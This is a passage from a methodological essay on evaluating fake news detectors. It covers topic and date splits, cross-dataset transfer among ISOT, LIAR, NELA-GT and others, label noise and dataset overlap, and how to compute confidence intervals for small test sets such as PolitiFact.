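Changing the topic lowers the score by 4.8 points when 46.1 percent of the articles are fake, and by 16.6 points when 11.9 percent are. The class mix alone explains less than 2 points of the larger drop. A tenfold rise in false alarms does little harm when nearly half the articles are fake, but a lot when few are. Most people would use a detector on news that contains few fakes, so the larger drop is more relevant to them.

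### Ranking and the cut-off

A model can rank articles well and still classify them badly if its cut-off is in the wrong place. The "best F1" column tests for this by moving the cut-off to its best position, whereas prior-matched scoring leaves it unchanged. On unseen topics, this would have raised the linear model's F1 from 0.807 to 0.889. Finding the best position takes labelled articles on the new topics, which someone using the model on fresh news wouldn't have.

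The rest of the loss comes from poorer ranking. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, or 5.2 points. This measure depends partly on the class mix, although Verma treats it as unaffected, because real articles that rank too high lower precision more when fakes are rare. The chronological test offers a rough check because its share of fakes was almost as low, at 11.3 percent. Average precision there was 0.9964, so the class mix probably explains only a few tenths of a point of the drop.

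ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the class mix, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The model put about one fake–real pair in 78 in the wrong order, compared with one in 2,000 before. Even with an AUC this high, 30 percent of the articles the model flagged as fake were real, and readers couldn't see that in a paper that reported only the AUC.

### DistilBERT's validation score

DistilBERT did slightly better than the linear model on the random split but far worse on unseen topics, where its F1 was 0.26. It caught 99.9 percent of the fake articles but labeled about 77 percent of Reuters' world news articles fake. Its precision was 0.149, slightly above the 0.119 it would have had by labeling every article fake.

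Most of this collapse came from the cut-off for labelling an article fake, since the best cut-off would have given an F1 of 0.80. But DistilBERT also ranked the articles worse than the linear model. Its prior-matched F1 was 0.689, little better than the 0.631 from calling every article fake.

This failure was not visible during training. DistilBERT's F1 on the validation set was 0.9995, because the validation articles covered the same topics as the training articles. The linear model scored 0.9928, so a researcher choosing by validation score would have picked DistilBERT, the model that failed. A validation set with different topics might have exposed the problem, but ISOT's real articles cover only two subjects, and one was used for training and the other for testing. Datasets with many publishers don't have this limitation, and Zhou and colleagues built their validation set from sites that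 appeared in neither the training set nor the test set.

Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training articles. F1 on unseen topics averaged 0.258. Even the best run had an average precision of 0.923, below the linear model's 0.9475. Verma concludes that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently instead of avoiding it.

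That may be true of DistilBERT on ISOT, but the comparison is flawed because DistilBERT's input kept punctuation and digits that the linear model's input lacked. Verma argues that this could only have favoured DistilBERT. However, extra cues that separate the training classes can also mislead a model on new topics, and running DistilBERT on the linear model's text would show whether they did. The pattern also did not hold in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where RoBERTa stayed ahead of logistic regression on unseen publishers when both were given only titles.

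### Why later dates made little difference

For the chronological test, Verma used only the period that contains both real and fake articles. The linear model's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.9774. The later articles included a smaller share of fakes, which would have lowered F1 to about 0.972 even if the model's error rates had stayed the same, so the later articles were no harder to classify than the others.

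Verma's explanation is that publishers' house styles hardly changed in 2016 and 2017. A chronological split exposes only shortcuts that stop working over time, so it didn't expose the classifier's reliance on house style.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar on NELA-GT. They trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018, tested it on each month of 2019 and found no clear link between accuracy and how much later the test articles were published. They had expected that the model might memorise events, since outlets often cover the same story at once. Over two days in October 2018, for example, more than 60 sources published over 100 articles on the trade deal between the United States, Canada and Mexico. But if reliable and unreliable sites both cover an event, recognising the event doesn't reveal an article's label.

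Both tests cover short periods. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that language models generalise less well as the gap in years between training and test text grows, especially when the test text is newer. Zhou and colleagues warn that a longer gap, or an event as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, could change their result.

Bozarth and Budak found lower scores on later articles for two word-based systems, but not for the style-based one, whose AUC was 0.82 on later articles and 0.80 on a random split. They chose the dividing dates at random, so some of their training sets must have been small. This could explain part of the drop.

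### Rumour datasets, where dates matter

Chronological splits have a much larger effect on some social media rumour datasets. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared random and chronological splits of four datasets in which a classifier must tell rumours from other posts. The four include PHEME, which covers nine breaking news events, and Weibo-16, the Chinese dataset from the duplicate experiment.

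| Dataset | Near-copies in test set, random | Near-copies in test set, chronological | BERT F1, random | BERT F1, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 23% | 2% | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 30% | 7% | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 16% | 3% | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo-16 | 14% | 4% | 91.2 | 87.5 |

"Near-copies" are test posts that differ by only a few words from a training post. In Twitter 16 and Weibo-16, the rumours and the other posts come from separate periods, so an ordinary chronological split would not work. Mu and colleagues sorted each class by date separately for these two datasets. (It also means that the date alone would give away the label.)

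On both Twitter datasets, BERT's accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing. Near-copies explain little of this drop. In the random split of Twitter 15, BERT correctly classified all 35 near-copies and 102 of the other 114 test posts, or 89 percent of those others. The near-copies therefore raised its accuracy by only about two points, to 92 percent. Its accuracy on the chronological split was 57 percent. A researcher who deleted the near-copies but kept the random split would have missed the problem.

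The likelier cause is that many posts tell the same story in different words. If one rumour appears in ten posts, they will usually all have the same label, so a model that recognises the story can classify them. The story is a cue here, as the publisher is in ISOT, but it goes out of date within days, much sooner than a publisher's house style. PHEME records the event behind each post, which allows a direct test. When Mu and colleagues trained BERT on all but one event and tested it on the one left out, its F1 averaged 70.7, slightly lower than on the chronological split.

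A follow-up, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023), split the original four-class Twitter 15 dataset by date in both directions. BERT was 61.5 percent accurate on a random split, 36.6 percent when trained on the oldest posts and tested on the newest, and 36.7 percent when trained on the newest and tested on the oldest. Because accuracy fell about equally in both directions, the problem on this dataset is that the test stories are unfamiliar, not that they are newer.

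The follow-up reports that BERT's accuracy rises with the share of vocabulary that the training and test sets have in common, with a correlation of 0.87 across five datasets. The correlation probably overstates how much vocabulary matters, because the two Twitter datasets have the least shared vocabulary but also have four classes instead of two, which lowers accuracy too.

Some shortcuts in the rumour data can also work under a chronological split. A model given only the comments on Weibo-16 posts was 93.8 percent accurate on the newest posts and 92.9 percent accurate on a random split. Comments on false rumours often contain words such as "false" or "really?", because readers have already debunked the rumour. The same model was only 73.0 percent accurate when trained on the newest posts and tested on the oldest, so the cue may not work equally well in every period. The non-rumours in Weibo-16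 also come from mainstream media, whose lasting house styles may be one reason BERT lost so little accuracy on the newest posts.

### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

When a classifier scores lower on a new kind of test set, the score alone doesn't show why. ISOT's subject labels depend on topic, but also on which part of a publication an article came from and when the compilers collected it. The fake articles in the test set may also come from different websites than those in training. Verma acknowledges that the topic test changes all of these at once, so topic alone may not explain the drop.

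Even a model that doesn't use shortcuts will normally score somewhat lower on an unfamiliar topic. A person who has learned to spot false claims about American elections may do worse on reports from the Middle East because they know less about the region. A researcher could estimate how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar subject matter by training a second model on some of the articles about the new topic and testing both models on the rest.

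A small drop in accuracy on unseen publishers may not mean that a model can judge individual stories. The labels in NELA-GT describe publishers, so even in a source-disjoint test, a model can do well by recognizing what disreputable sites generally look like.

Zhou and colleagues recommend separating both publishers and dates, which removes more shortcuts than either split alone but discards a lot of data. Suppose 80 percent of the articles come from the training publishers and 80 percent of each publisher's articles predate the cut-off. The training set then gets 64 percent of the articles and the test set 4 percent. The other 32 percent are left out because they are either newer articles from training publishers or older articles from test publishers.

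## Tests on a different dataset

No matter how a researcher splits a corpus, the same people collected and labelled both parts. In a cross-dataset test, the researcher trains a classifier on one corpus and runs it on another that different people collected and labelled, keeping the vocabulary, word weights and cut-off unchanged.

Researchers should compare the score on the second corpus with its majority rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. It also helps to compare it with the score of a classifier trained on the second corpus. Some labels are hard for any model to predict, and a low score on those is weak evidence about the first corpus.

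### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma trained three models on all 38,826 distinct ISOT articles and tested them on the 1,267 statements in LIAR's test set. To get two classes, Verma counted "pants on fire", "false" and "barely true" as fake and the other three ratings as real, so 43.6 percent of the statements are labeled fake.

| Model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Fake statements flagged | Real statements flagged |
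|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "real" | 56.4% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 50.7% | 0.540 | 66% | 61% |
| Linear model from the topic test | 52.0% | 0.562 | 70% | 62% |
| DistilBERT | 53.7% | 0.569 | 64% | 54% |

All three classifiers are less accurate than always answering "real". They flag most statements as fake, whether PolitiFact rated them true or not. A likely reason is that a remark from a debate or a TV ad doesn't read like a Reuters report, and everything in ISOT that doesn't read like Reuters is labelled fake.

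DistilBERT ranks LIAR statements slightly better than chance, although Verma writes that none of the models do. Its ROC-AUC is 0.569, and with a test set of this size the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.016, which puts the score about four standard errors above chance. The models learned something that carries over to LIAR, but far too little to be useful.

LIAR is difficult even for classifiers trained on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of classifier on an extended version of LIAR and tested them on held-out statements from the same dataset. The F1 scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. The fall from 99 percent to near chance therefore exaggerates how badly the classifiers transfer to a new dataset, because most of that gap would remain even for a model trained on LIAR.

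### Political news from the same years

LIAR differs from ISOT in almost every way. Earlier cross-dataset tests had often changed the topic as well as the dataset. Gautam and Jerripothula, for example, found that a model trained on political news lost 39 points of accuracy on celebrity news. In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2022), Hoy and Koulouri asked whether classifiers would do better if the topic and period stayed the same.

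The researchers used four datasets of political news, mostly about the 2016 US election: ISOT, two datasets from Kaggle and a 422-article version of FakeNewsNet. They compared the datasets to reduce the risk that the same articles appeared in more than one. On each dataset they trained 30 classifiers, combining six learning methods with five ways of representing the text, and tested every classifier on the other three datasets. All four datasets have nearly equal numbers of fake and real articles, so random guessing would score about 50 percent.

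| Training data | Average accuracy, same dataset | Average accuracy, other three |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle "Fake or Real" | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet (political) | 54% | 54% |

ISOT is about seven times the size of "Fake or Real", but the classifiers trained on it did no better. This casts doubt on Hoy and Koulouri's suggestion that the datasets are too small to train general models.

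The 36 percent is the strangest result in the table because it is below the 50 percent a classifier would score by guessing. A classifier that is reliably wrong must have learned something, and reversing its answers would give 64 percent. The simplest explanation is that the competition's labels were reversed relative to the other datasets.

Two pieces of evidence support this. Hoy and Koulouri listed the words that most influenced a classifier's decisions. For the competition data, the words associated with "fake" include "Mr", "Ms", "York" and "percent", which looks like the house style of the *New York Times*. When Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the same competition's data, it was 81.7 percent accurate on ISOT, but it would have scored about 18 percent if the labels had been reversed.

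If the labels were reversed, the other averages are also too low, because each includes the competition data as one of three test sets. An ISOT classifier that scored 35 percent on that data would have scored 65 percent with the correct labels, raising its average from 52 to 62 percent. The drop would still be large, but the claim that classifiers do no better than guessing on similar news would no longer hold.

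### Which training data transfers

Kishi and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on each of four corpora. The table gives macro F1, with the same-dataset results in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle competition | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competition | **0.631** | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | **0.768** | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | **0.999** |
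| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

ISOT was the easiest corpus to test on but the worst to train on. The model trained on it was 54.8 percent accurate on the competition data and 28.5 percent on FakeNewsNet, where always answering "real" would score about 75 percent.

These scores imply that the ISOT model gave nearly every article in both corpora the same label, which must have been "fake" on FakeNewsNet. A program that gives every article the same label has a macro F1 of *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.548 gives a macro F1 of 0.354, which matches the table exactly, and an accuracy of 0.285 gives 0.222, which matches almost exactly.

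This lopsided result is better evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone. If ISOT and the competition data used different definitions of fake news, models should transfer poorly in both directions, but the model trained on the competition data scored 0.816 on ISOT. Shared articles or publishers would also tend to help in both directions. A rule like "real if it reads like Reuters, otherwise fake" fits the result much better, because it would work perfectly on ISOT and label almost everything in other datasets fake.

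Classifiers trained on NELA-GT-2019 did best on other datasets, although its labels rate publishers rather than individual articles. It has far more articles than the other datasets and draws on 261 sources, so a classifier can't recognize "real" news by a single house style. Adding its articles and labels to the training data of the three smaller corpora raised F1 by an average of 27 points on other datasets and lowered it by 0.7 points on the same dataset.

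The smaller corpora contributed little to that gain. In five of the six cross-dataset pairs, NELA-GT-2019 scored higher alone than with the smaller corpus added. The exception was adding ISOT, which raised the score on the competition data slightly, from 0.671 to 0.704.

Kishi and colleagues also used the NELA articles without their labels, training the model to give stable answers when its input changes slightly. This helped a little on the same dataset but lowered the competition model's score on ISOT from 0.816 to 0.616. They suggest that the method spreads whatever bias the labelled articles contain.

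### Twelve methods on ten datasets

Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing twelve methods on ten English datasets. The datasets range in size from a set of 326 political articles to ISOT, and include tweets about COVID-19, reports on the Syrian war and stories about the Notre-Dame fire. The table gives the median F1 for some of the methods. DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and MERMAID is built for transfer and combines several specialised networks.

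| Method | Trained and tested on the same dataset | Trained on one, tested on another | Trained on nine, tested on the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.765 | 0.520 | unclear |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | unclear |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID | not tested | not tested | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted without examples | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

(The paper prints identical scores for logistic regression and BERT on all ten datasets in the last experiment, which is probably a copying error.)

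DeBERTa's lead over logistic regression shrinks from 10 points to 1.5 when the test data come from another corpus. Training on nine datasets helps, but DeBERTa still scores far lower than it does on data from its training datasets. MERMAID did best among the trained methods on six of the ten unseen datasets, but it needs a lot of data and did worse than DeBERTa when both were trained on only 200 articles from each dataset.

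In one experiment, DeBERTa trained on no ISOT articles and had an F1 of 0.83 on ISOT. In the other, it trained on only 2,000 texts, 200 of them from ISOT, and reached 0.98 on the rest of ISOT. DeBERTa needed only a small sample of ISOT to learn whatever distinguishes its two classes.

It is harder to tell which single dataset produced the best models. The paper has a table of averages for each dataset, but its caption describes the columns as training sets, and the discussion treats some of them as test sets. On either reading, the results involving ISOT are close to the bottom, with DeBERTa averaging 0.46 to 0.47.

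Nobody trained Qwen3-32B on any of these datasets, so its steady 0.77 doesn't measure transfer. Its three scores differ only in which articles it was tested on. They show that many of the labels can be predicted without learning a dataset's quirks, unless the model had already seen the articles during its earlier training. Adding a few labelled examples from a different dataset usually made little difference to its scores or those of the other language models, and sometimes lowered them.

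### Language models on new articles

In *Too Good to Be True?* (2025), Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo tested four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 184 articles they had collected themselves, half of them true. They told the models to ignore any facts they knew and judge only the text, by its coherence, arguments, use of sources and sensationalism. The models they tested are now well behind the best.

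In the first experiment, the models caught between 94.6 and 100 percent of the fake articles, but only Llama 3.1-70B recognised more than 90 percent of the true ones. A model that labels too many articles fake will still catch nearly all the fakes, so the detection rate for fake articles means little without the rate for true ones. The models also had to mark the false passages, and the study reports consistently low performance overall.

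Gambarra and colleagues conclude that classifiers which see only the text may be much weaker than published scores suggest. Their experiment can't show this directly, because they trained no models and so didn't test transfer from one dataset to another. They also took the true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and the fake ones from stories that fact-checking sites had debunked, so even a high score could have come from recognising professional news writing.

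### Other causes of a drop

A classifier can fail on a second dataset even if it used no shortcut on the first. Any of the following differences could lower its score, and most cross-dataset tests change several at once.

Datasets define fake news differently. Two of the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used count satire as real, because their compilers wanted to separate it from deliberate deception. A model trained on a corpus that counts satire as fake would be marked wrong on those articles even if it recognised every one as satire. Similarly, a speech with one wrong number might be rated "half true", which counts as real in the two-class version of LIAR, while another dataset could label the same speech fake.

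Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without the satire datasets and found much the same pattern, so satire can't be the main cause in their results. They also attribute the low scores on LIAR to its unusual labels, but that explains only part of the problem. DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.45 on LIAR after training on the other nine datasets, and still only 0.63 after training on LIAR itself, where the label definitions match.

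One way to check is to report results for each original rating. If a model trained on ISOT can separate "pants on fire" from "true" and fails only on the middle ratings, the two datasets probably differ in where they draw the line between real and fake. If it also fails on the extremes, moving that line won't help. A researcher could also relabel a sample of the test items by the training corpus's rules and see whether the score improves.

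**Text length.** Verma acknowledges that going from ISOT to LIAR changes both the source and the length of the text. Verma checked that every LIAR statement contains at least one term from the ISOT model's vocabulary, but this is a weak control because a single word such as "president" would be enough. Training on ISOT's headlines instead of its articles would be a better one, because headlines are about as short as LIAR's statements and still predict ISOT's labels very well.

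The averages reported by Dell'Oglio and colleagues don't support their conclusion that a change of genre, between news articles and shorter or mixed material, does substantial harm by itself. DeBERTa averaged 0.57 when the training and test datasets both consisted of articles, 0.52 when neither did, and 0.53 or 0.55 when only one did, depending on which one.

An older experiment used different labels but still trained and tested on full articles. In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) trained an SVM on about 20,000 articles labelled by publisher as trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda. Its F1 was 0.96 on development data and 0.75 on test articles from other websites.

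Torabi Asr and Taboada then ran the model on 1,380 articles about the 2016 election that BuzzFeed's fact-checkers had rated one by one. The model's most common answer was "hoax" in every rating category, including "mostly true". On 145 articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had covered, its answers followed the ratings more closely. The Snopes articles cover many topics, so the researchers suspect the model relied partly on topic, which was no help when every article was about the same election.

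**Class mix** is the easiest difference to deal with, by balancing the test set or using prior-matched scoring. It can't explain the ISOT-to-LIAR result, since the share of fakes was similar in both corpora (46 and 44 percent) and the ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on class mix, was also low.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show whether a change in class mix explains a drop in score. The model that Kishi and colleagues trained on NELA-GT-2019 had a macro F1 of 0.787 on held-out articles from that release and 0.613 on the 2020 release, which follows the same labelling policy. The share of fakes also rose, from 22 to 52 percent. If the model flagged about as many of the 2019 articles as were fake, it must have caught about 67 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the real articles. With those error rates and the 2020 class mix, macro F1 would be 0.78, so the change in class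 mix would account for almost none of the drop. New publishers and new events are more likely causes, as the later release covers 519 sources.

**Label noise.** If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random, a two-class model with true accuracy *a* will have a measured accuracy of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would score 66 percent if 30 percent of the labels were wrong.

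Automatic collection can produce that much noise. Torabi Asr and Taboada first gathered every article that Snopes linked to and gave each one the rating of the claim on the Snopes page. They then checked 312 of these articles by hand and found that only 145 made the claim. Most of the others gave background. Hand checking was not always easy either, since the first two annotators disagreed on nearly half of the articles.

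Noise may also explain an odd result from Kishi and colleagues. Their BERT model, trained on the competition's own data, was only 63.2 percent accurate on the competition's test file, whereas Hoy and Koulouri averaged 90 percent when they trained and tested on separate parts of the training file. Kishi and colleagues attribute the lower score to the official split, which they say prevents leakage. But competitions usually keep the true test labels secret, so the labels used here may be wrong. No method in the study exceeded 71 percent on this file, even when trained on other data. If BERT's real accuracy was 95 percent, about 35 percent of the labels would have to be wrong to produce its score. Checking a hundred labels by hand would show which explanation is right.

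The 2025 follow-up by Hoy and Koulouri, which uses fact-checked Facebook articles, avoids several of these problems. The training and test data both consist of whole web pages, and each test sample has 500 fake and 500 true articles. Fine-tuned BERT still fell from 100 to 68 percent, and the models based on words or word representations lost 28 points on average. Neither text length nor the class mix can explain these drops.

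Even there, shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The articles come from different years, and fact-checkers tend to pick stories that look doubtful, so the true ones may resemble fakes more than ordinary news does. Hoy and Koulouri also didn't train a model on the Facebook articles. If such a model reached only 75 percent, most of the drop would reflect how hard those articles are to judge from their text.

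If a model scores 99 percent on ISOT but fails on another dataset, that still refutes the claim that such a score means a model can be expected to detect fake news elsewhere, whatever caused the failure.

### When transfer looks better than it is

The opposite mistake is to trust a high score on a second dataset that isn't separate from the first. Hoy and Koulouri point out that popular datasets circulate under several names. Their examples include ISOT, which has a copy on Kaggle, and "Fake or Real", which appears to be identical to a dataset on GitHub called KDnuggets. Someone who trained a classifier on one copy and tested it on the other would see near-perfect transfer.

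Merged corpora cause a subtler version of the problem. If ISOT makes up 62 percent of WELFake, as the article counts suggest, a model that has memorized its ISOT training articles and guesses at random on everything else would be right on 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 81 percent, of WELFake. Hoy and Koulouri raise the same doubt about an experiment by Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, who used ISOT and a merged collection of 79,548 articles that may contain ISOT. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when models trained on ISOT were tested on the collection, but only about 15 points in the other direction. Hoy and Koulouri also suspect that overlap is behind the good transfer across four datasets reported in a 2021 paper by a different Verma and colleagues.

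Searching for near-duplicates across the two corpora before training would catch most shared articles but not shared publishers, such as Reuters, which NELA-GT-2019 may contain. NELA-GT records the source of each article, so a researcher could remove Reuters articles and any others that credit the agency, retrain the model and check whether it still scores about 0.961 on ISOT.

If the score stayed high, the model could still be using a shortcut that works on both corpora. News agencies write alike, so a model that learned to label articles in the Associated Press's style as true would probably do the same with Reuters articles. To rule that out, the second dataset would need true and false articles written in the same style, like the news stories and the fake versions that paid workers wrote of them.

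## Small test sets and chance

Even a test set without copies or shortcuts gives only an estimate of a classifier's accuracy, because another random sample of articles from the same sources would give a different score. With several thousand test articles, the difference is usually a fraction of a point. Some fake news benchmarks have test sets of only a few dozen articles, and the difference can then be ten points or more.

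### Confidence intervals

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the classifier's true accuracy, which is the share of articles it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar ones. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The textbook 95 percent confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed accuracy and *n* is the number of test items. For 99 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 97.0 to 101.0 percent, although accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. For 100 out of 100, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the classifier never makes mistakes.

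*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated results with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. On tests of 100 items, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula does much worse when true accuracy is close to 100 percent. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99 percent has a 37 percent chance of making no errors on 100 items, in which case the interval shrinks to the single value of 100 percent and misses the true accuracy. The 95 percent interval would therefore contain this classifier's true accuracy only about 63 percent of the time.

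Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others. It consists of every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. The difference from the textbook formula is that Wilson calculates the standard error from the possible true accuracy instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± (*z*/2*n*)√(4*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

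For 99 correct out of 100, this is (0.99 + 0.0192 ± 0.0274)/1.0384, or 94.6 to 99.8 percent. A classifier reported to be 99 percent accurate on 100 articles may therefore get one article in 20 wrong. The Wilson interval isn't exact either. In the example with a true accuracy of 99 percent, it would contain the true value about 92 percent of the time.

A simpler formula, the rule of three, applies when a test produces no errors. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when none of the *n* patients in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, where *e* is the error rate that would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors. The solution is *e* ≈ 3.0/*n*.

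| Test items | Interval for a score of 99% | Lowest plausible accuracy after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.6–99.8% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 98.2–99.5% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 98.8–99.2% | 99.97% |

(The Wilson interval for a perfect score on 100 items starts a little lower, at 96.3 percent, because it leaves 2.5 percent in each tail instead of 5 percent in one.)

Chance doesn't explain why ISOT scores are so high. Verma's best linear model made 68 errors on 7,766 test articles, which gives a Wilson interval of 98.9 to 99.3 percent for its accuracy. Verma got the same range by bootstrapping, drawing 2,000 new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats, and measuring how much the score varied. If the model's true accuracy on such articles were 95 percent, it would have made about 388 errors.

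F1 isn't a simple share of correct answers, so its standard error needs a different formula. Bowyer and colleagues give the approximation √(*F*(1 − *F*)(2 − *F*)/(2TP + FP + FN)), where *F* is the F1 score, TP the number of fakes caught, FP the false alarms and FN the fakes missed. With the counts from Verma's confusion matrix, this formula gives an interval of 0.988 to 0.993. On small test sets, the approximation fails in much the same way as the textbook interval for accuracy.

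### PolitiFact's small test sets

The PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet is much smaller, and its size depends on the version. *Causal Understanding of Fake News Dissemination on Social Media* (2020) lists 1,056 articles. *A Macro- and Micro-Hierarchical Transfer Learning Framework for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection* (2025) lists 686 and holds out a random 10 percent, about 69 articles, for testing.

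Researchers who study how news spreads often use a version with only 314 articles, half of them fake. Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, built it by linking each article to the Twitter accounts that shared it and collecting up to 200 recent posts from each account. They used 20 percent of the articles for training, 10 percent for validation and 70 percent for testing. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *TAGFN*, kept this division and report 62 training articles, 31 validation articles and 221 test articles. A 70 percent test share is unusually large, and a more typical 20 percent would leave only 63 articles for testing.

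Others use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, test on each fold after training on the other nine, and average the ten scores. Every article is used for testing once, but each fold of the 314-article version has only about 31 articles. The table compares these test sets with GossipCop's.

| Test set | Articles | Effect of one error | Interval for a score of 85% |
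|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, one fold of ten | 31 | 3.2 points | 69–94% |
| PolitiFact, 10% of 686 | 69 | 1.4 points | 75–92% |
| PolitiFact, 70% of 314 | 221 | 0.5 points | 80–89% |
| GossipCop, 70% of 5,464 | 3,826 | 0.03 points | 84–86% |

Many published differences in accuracy on PolitiFact are smaller than these intervals. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4.1, given no labelled examples, "surpasses" a network trained on the dataset, with 84.62 percent accuracy against 84.16. On 221 articles, that is 187 correct answers against 186. They also tested GPT-5 and o3, then repeated the test on all three language models with one labelled example per class. All six scores lie between 185 and 189 correct answers, and these differences are too small to rank the three models.

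Larger differences can still be informative. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, classified 113 of the 221 articles correctly without examples and 173 with one example per class. A gain of 60 is far too large to come from a lucky choice of test articles, although a different pair of examples might have helped less.

Dou and colleagues reported that their method scored 84.62 percent and an earlier one 83.16 percent, averaged over five runs. They mark the difference as statistically significant, although it amounts to about three of the 221 test articles. If their test compared the scores of the five runs, and every run used the same test articles, it showed only that the gap was larger than the variation between training runs. More runs would make the average on those articles more precise, but they wouldn't show how the models compare on other articles.

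### Whether the sharing network helps

Dou and colleagues use a graph neural network because false stories may spread differently from true ones. The network represents an article and the accounts that shared it as points, links them according to who probably passed the article to whom, and repeatedly combines each point's features with those of its neighbours.

Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested whether these links matter. They compared five graph networks with a plain neural network that averages the features of all the points and ignores the links. They gave all the models the same features and scored them with ten-fold cross-validation. GCNFN, which also receives the article's text separately, was the best graph network on both datasets.

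The paper gives two sets of figures for the plain network and doesn't explain the difference. Only the figures in its table have confidence intervals.

| Dataset | GCNFN | Plain network, in the text | Plain network, in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 93.9% | 90.8% ± 3.0 |
| PolitiFact | 82.7% ± 5.5 | 80.9% | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

Karn and Jensen conclude that the plain network comes within one or two points of the graph networks, often with overlapping intervals. Its gap to GCNFN is about two points on each dataset in the paper's text, but 5.3 points on GossipCop and 8.4 on PolitiFact in the table. The GossipCop intervals in the table don't overlap, since one ends at 93.8 and the other starts at 94.5. The PolitiFact intervals are so wide that the gap could be due to chance.

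Even the larger gap on GossipCop may not come from the links. The other four graph networks in the table scored between 91.2 and 91.7 percent, within a point of the plain network. GCNFN's separate copy of the article's text could explain its lead, because the plain network dilutes the text by averaging it with the accounts, about 57 per article.

Karn and Jensen's experiments with altered data support their conclusion more strongly. When they rewired the links at random, every model they name still scored above 90 percent on GossipCop. When they instead shuffled the features among the points, two of the graph networks scored no better than chance. Two others stayed at around 80 percent, which Karn and Jensen attribute to coarse differences such as the number of accounts that shared an article. More than three quarters of the points are linked directly to the article, so most of the sharing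 networks have little structure for a model to learn from.

Dou and colleagues found that the links helped. Removing them from one version of the method lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 81.6 percent on PolitiFact and from 95.5 to 93.9 percent on GossipCop. The drop is about nine articles on PolitiFact and about 59 on GossipCop, so the GossipCop result is better evidence that the links carry some information, even though its drop is smaller in percentage points. Still, 1.6 points is a small gain for a method promoted mainly for its use of the network.

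The uncertainty in these results comes from more than the size of the test set. Each GossipCop fold has about 546 articles. If Karn and Jensen calculated their intervals from the spread of the ten fold scores, randomly assigning articles to folds would produce an interval of only about ±0.9 points for the plain network. They reported ±3.0, so the training itself probably gave unstable results. On PolitiFact, the same calculation gives ±5.6 points, so the small folds could account for most of the reported ±7.4.

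### Many articles from few publishers

The Wilson formula assumes that the result for each test article is independent of the others. If a classifier has learned to recognise publishers, its answers for one publisher tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a test set might contain 2,000 articles, 100 from each of 20 publishers that weren't in the training data. If the classifier misjudges one publisher's style, it may get all 100 of that publisher's articles wrong, which is closer to one independent error than to 100.

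Statisticians call such groups clusters. The correlation *r* measures how much more alike the classifier's results are on two articles from the same publisher than on two from different publishers. It is 0 if the result on one article doesn't help predict the result on another from the same publisher, and 1 if the classifier always gets either all or none of a publisher's articles right.

The variance of the number of correct answers on *m* articles from one publisher is the sum of *m* terms for single articles and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for pairs, each *r* times as large as a single-article term. The variance is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the articles were independent. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls this factor the design effect and applies it to groups of students.

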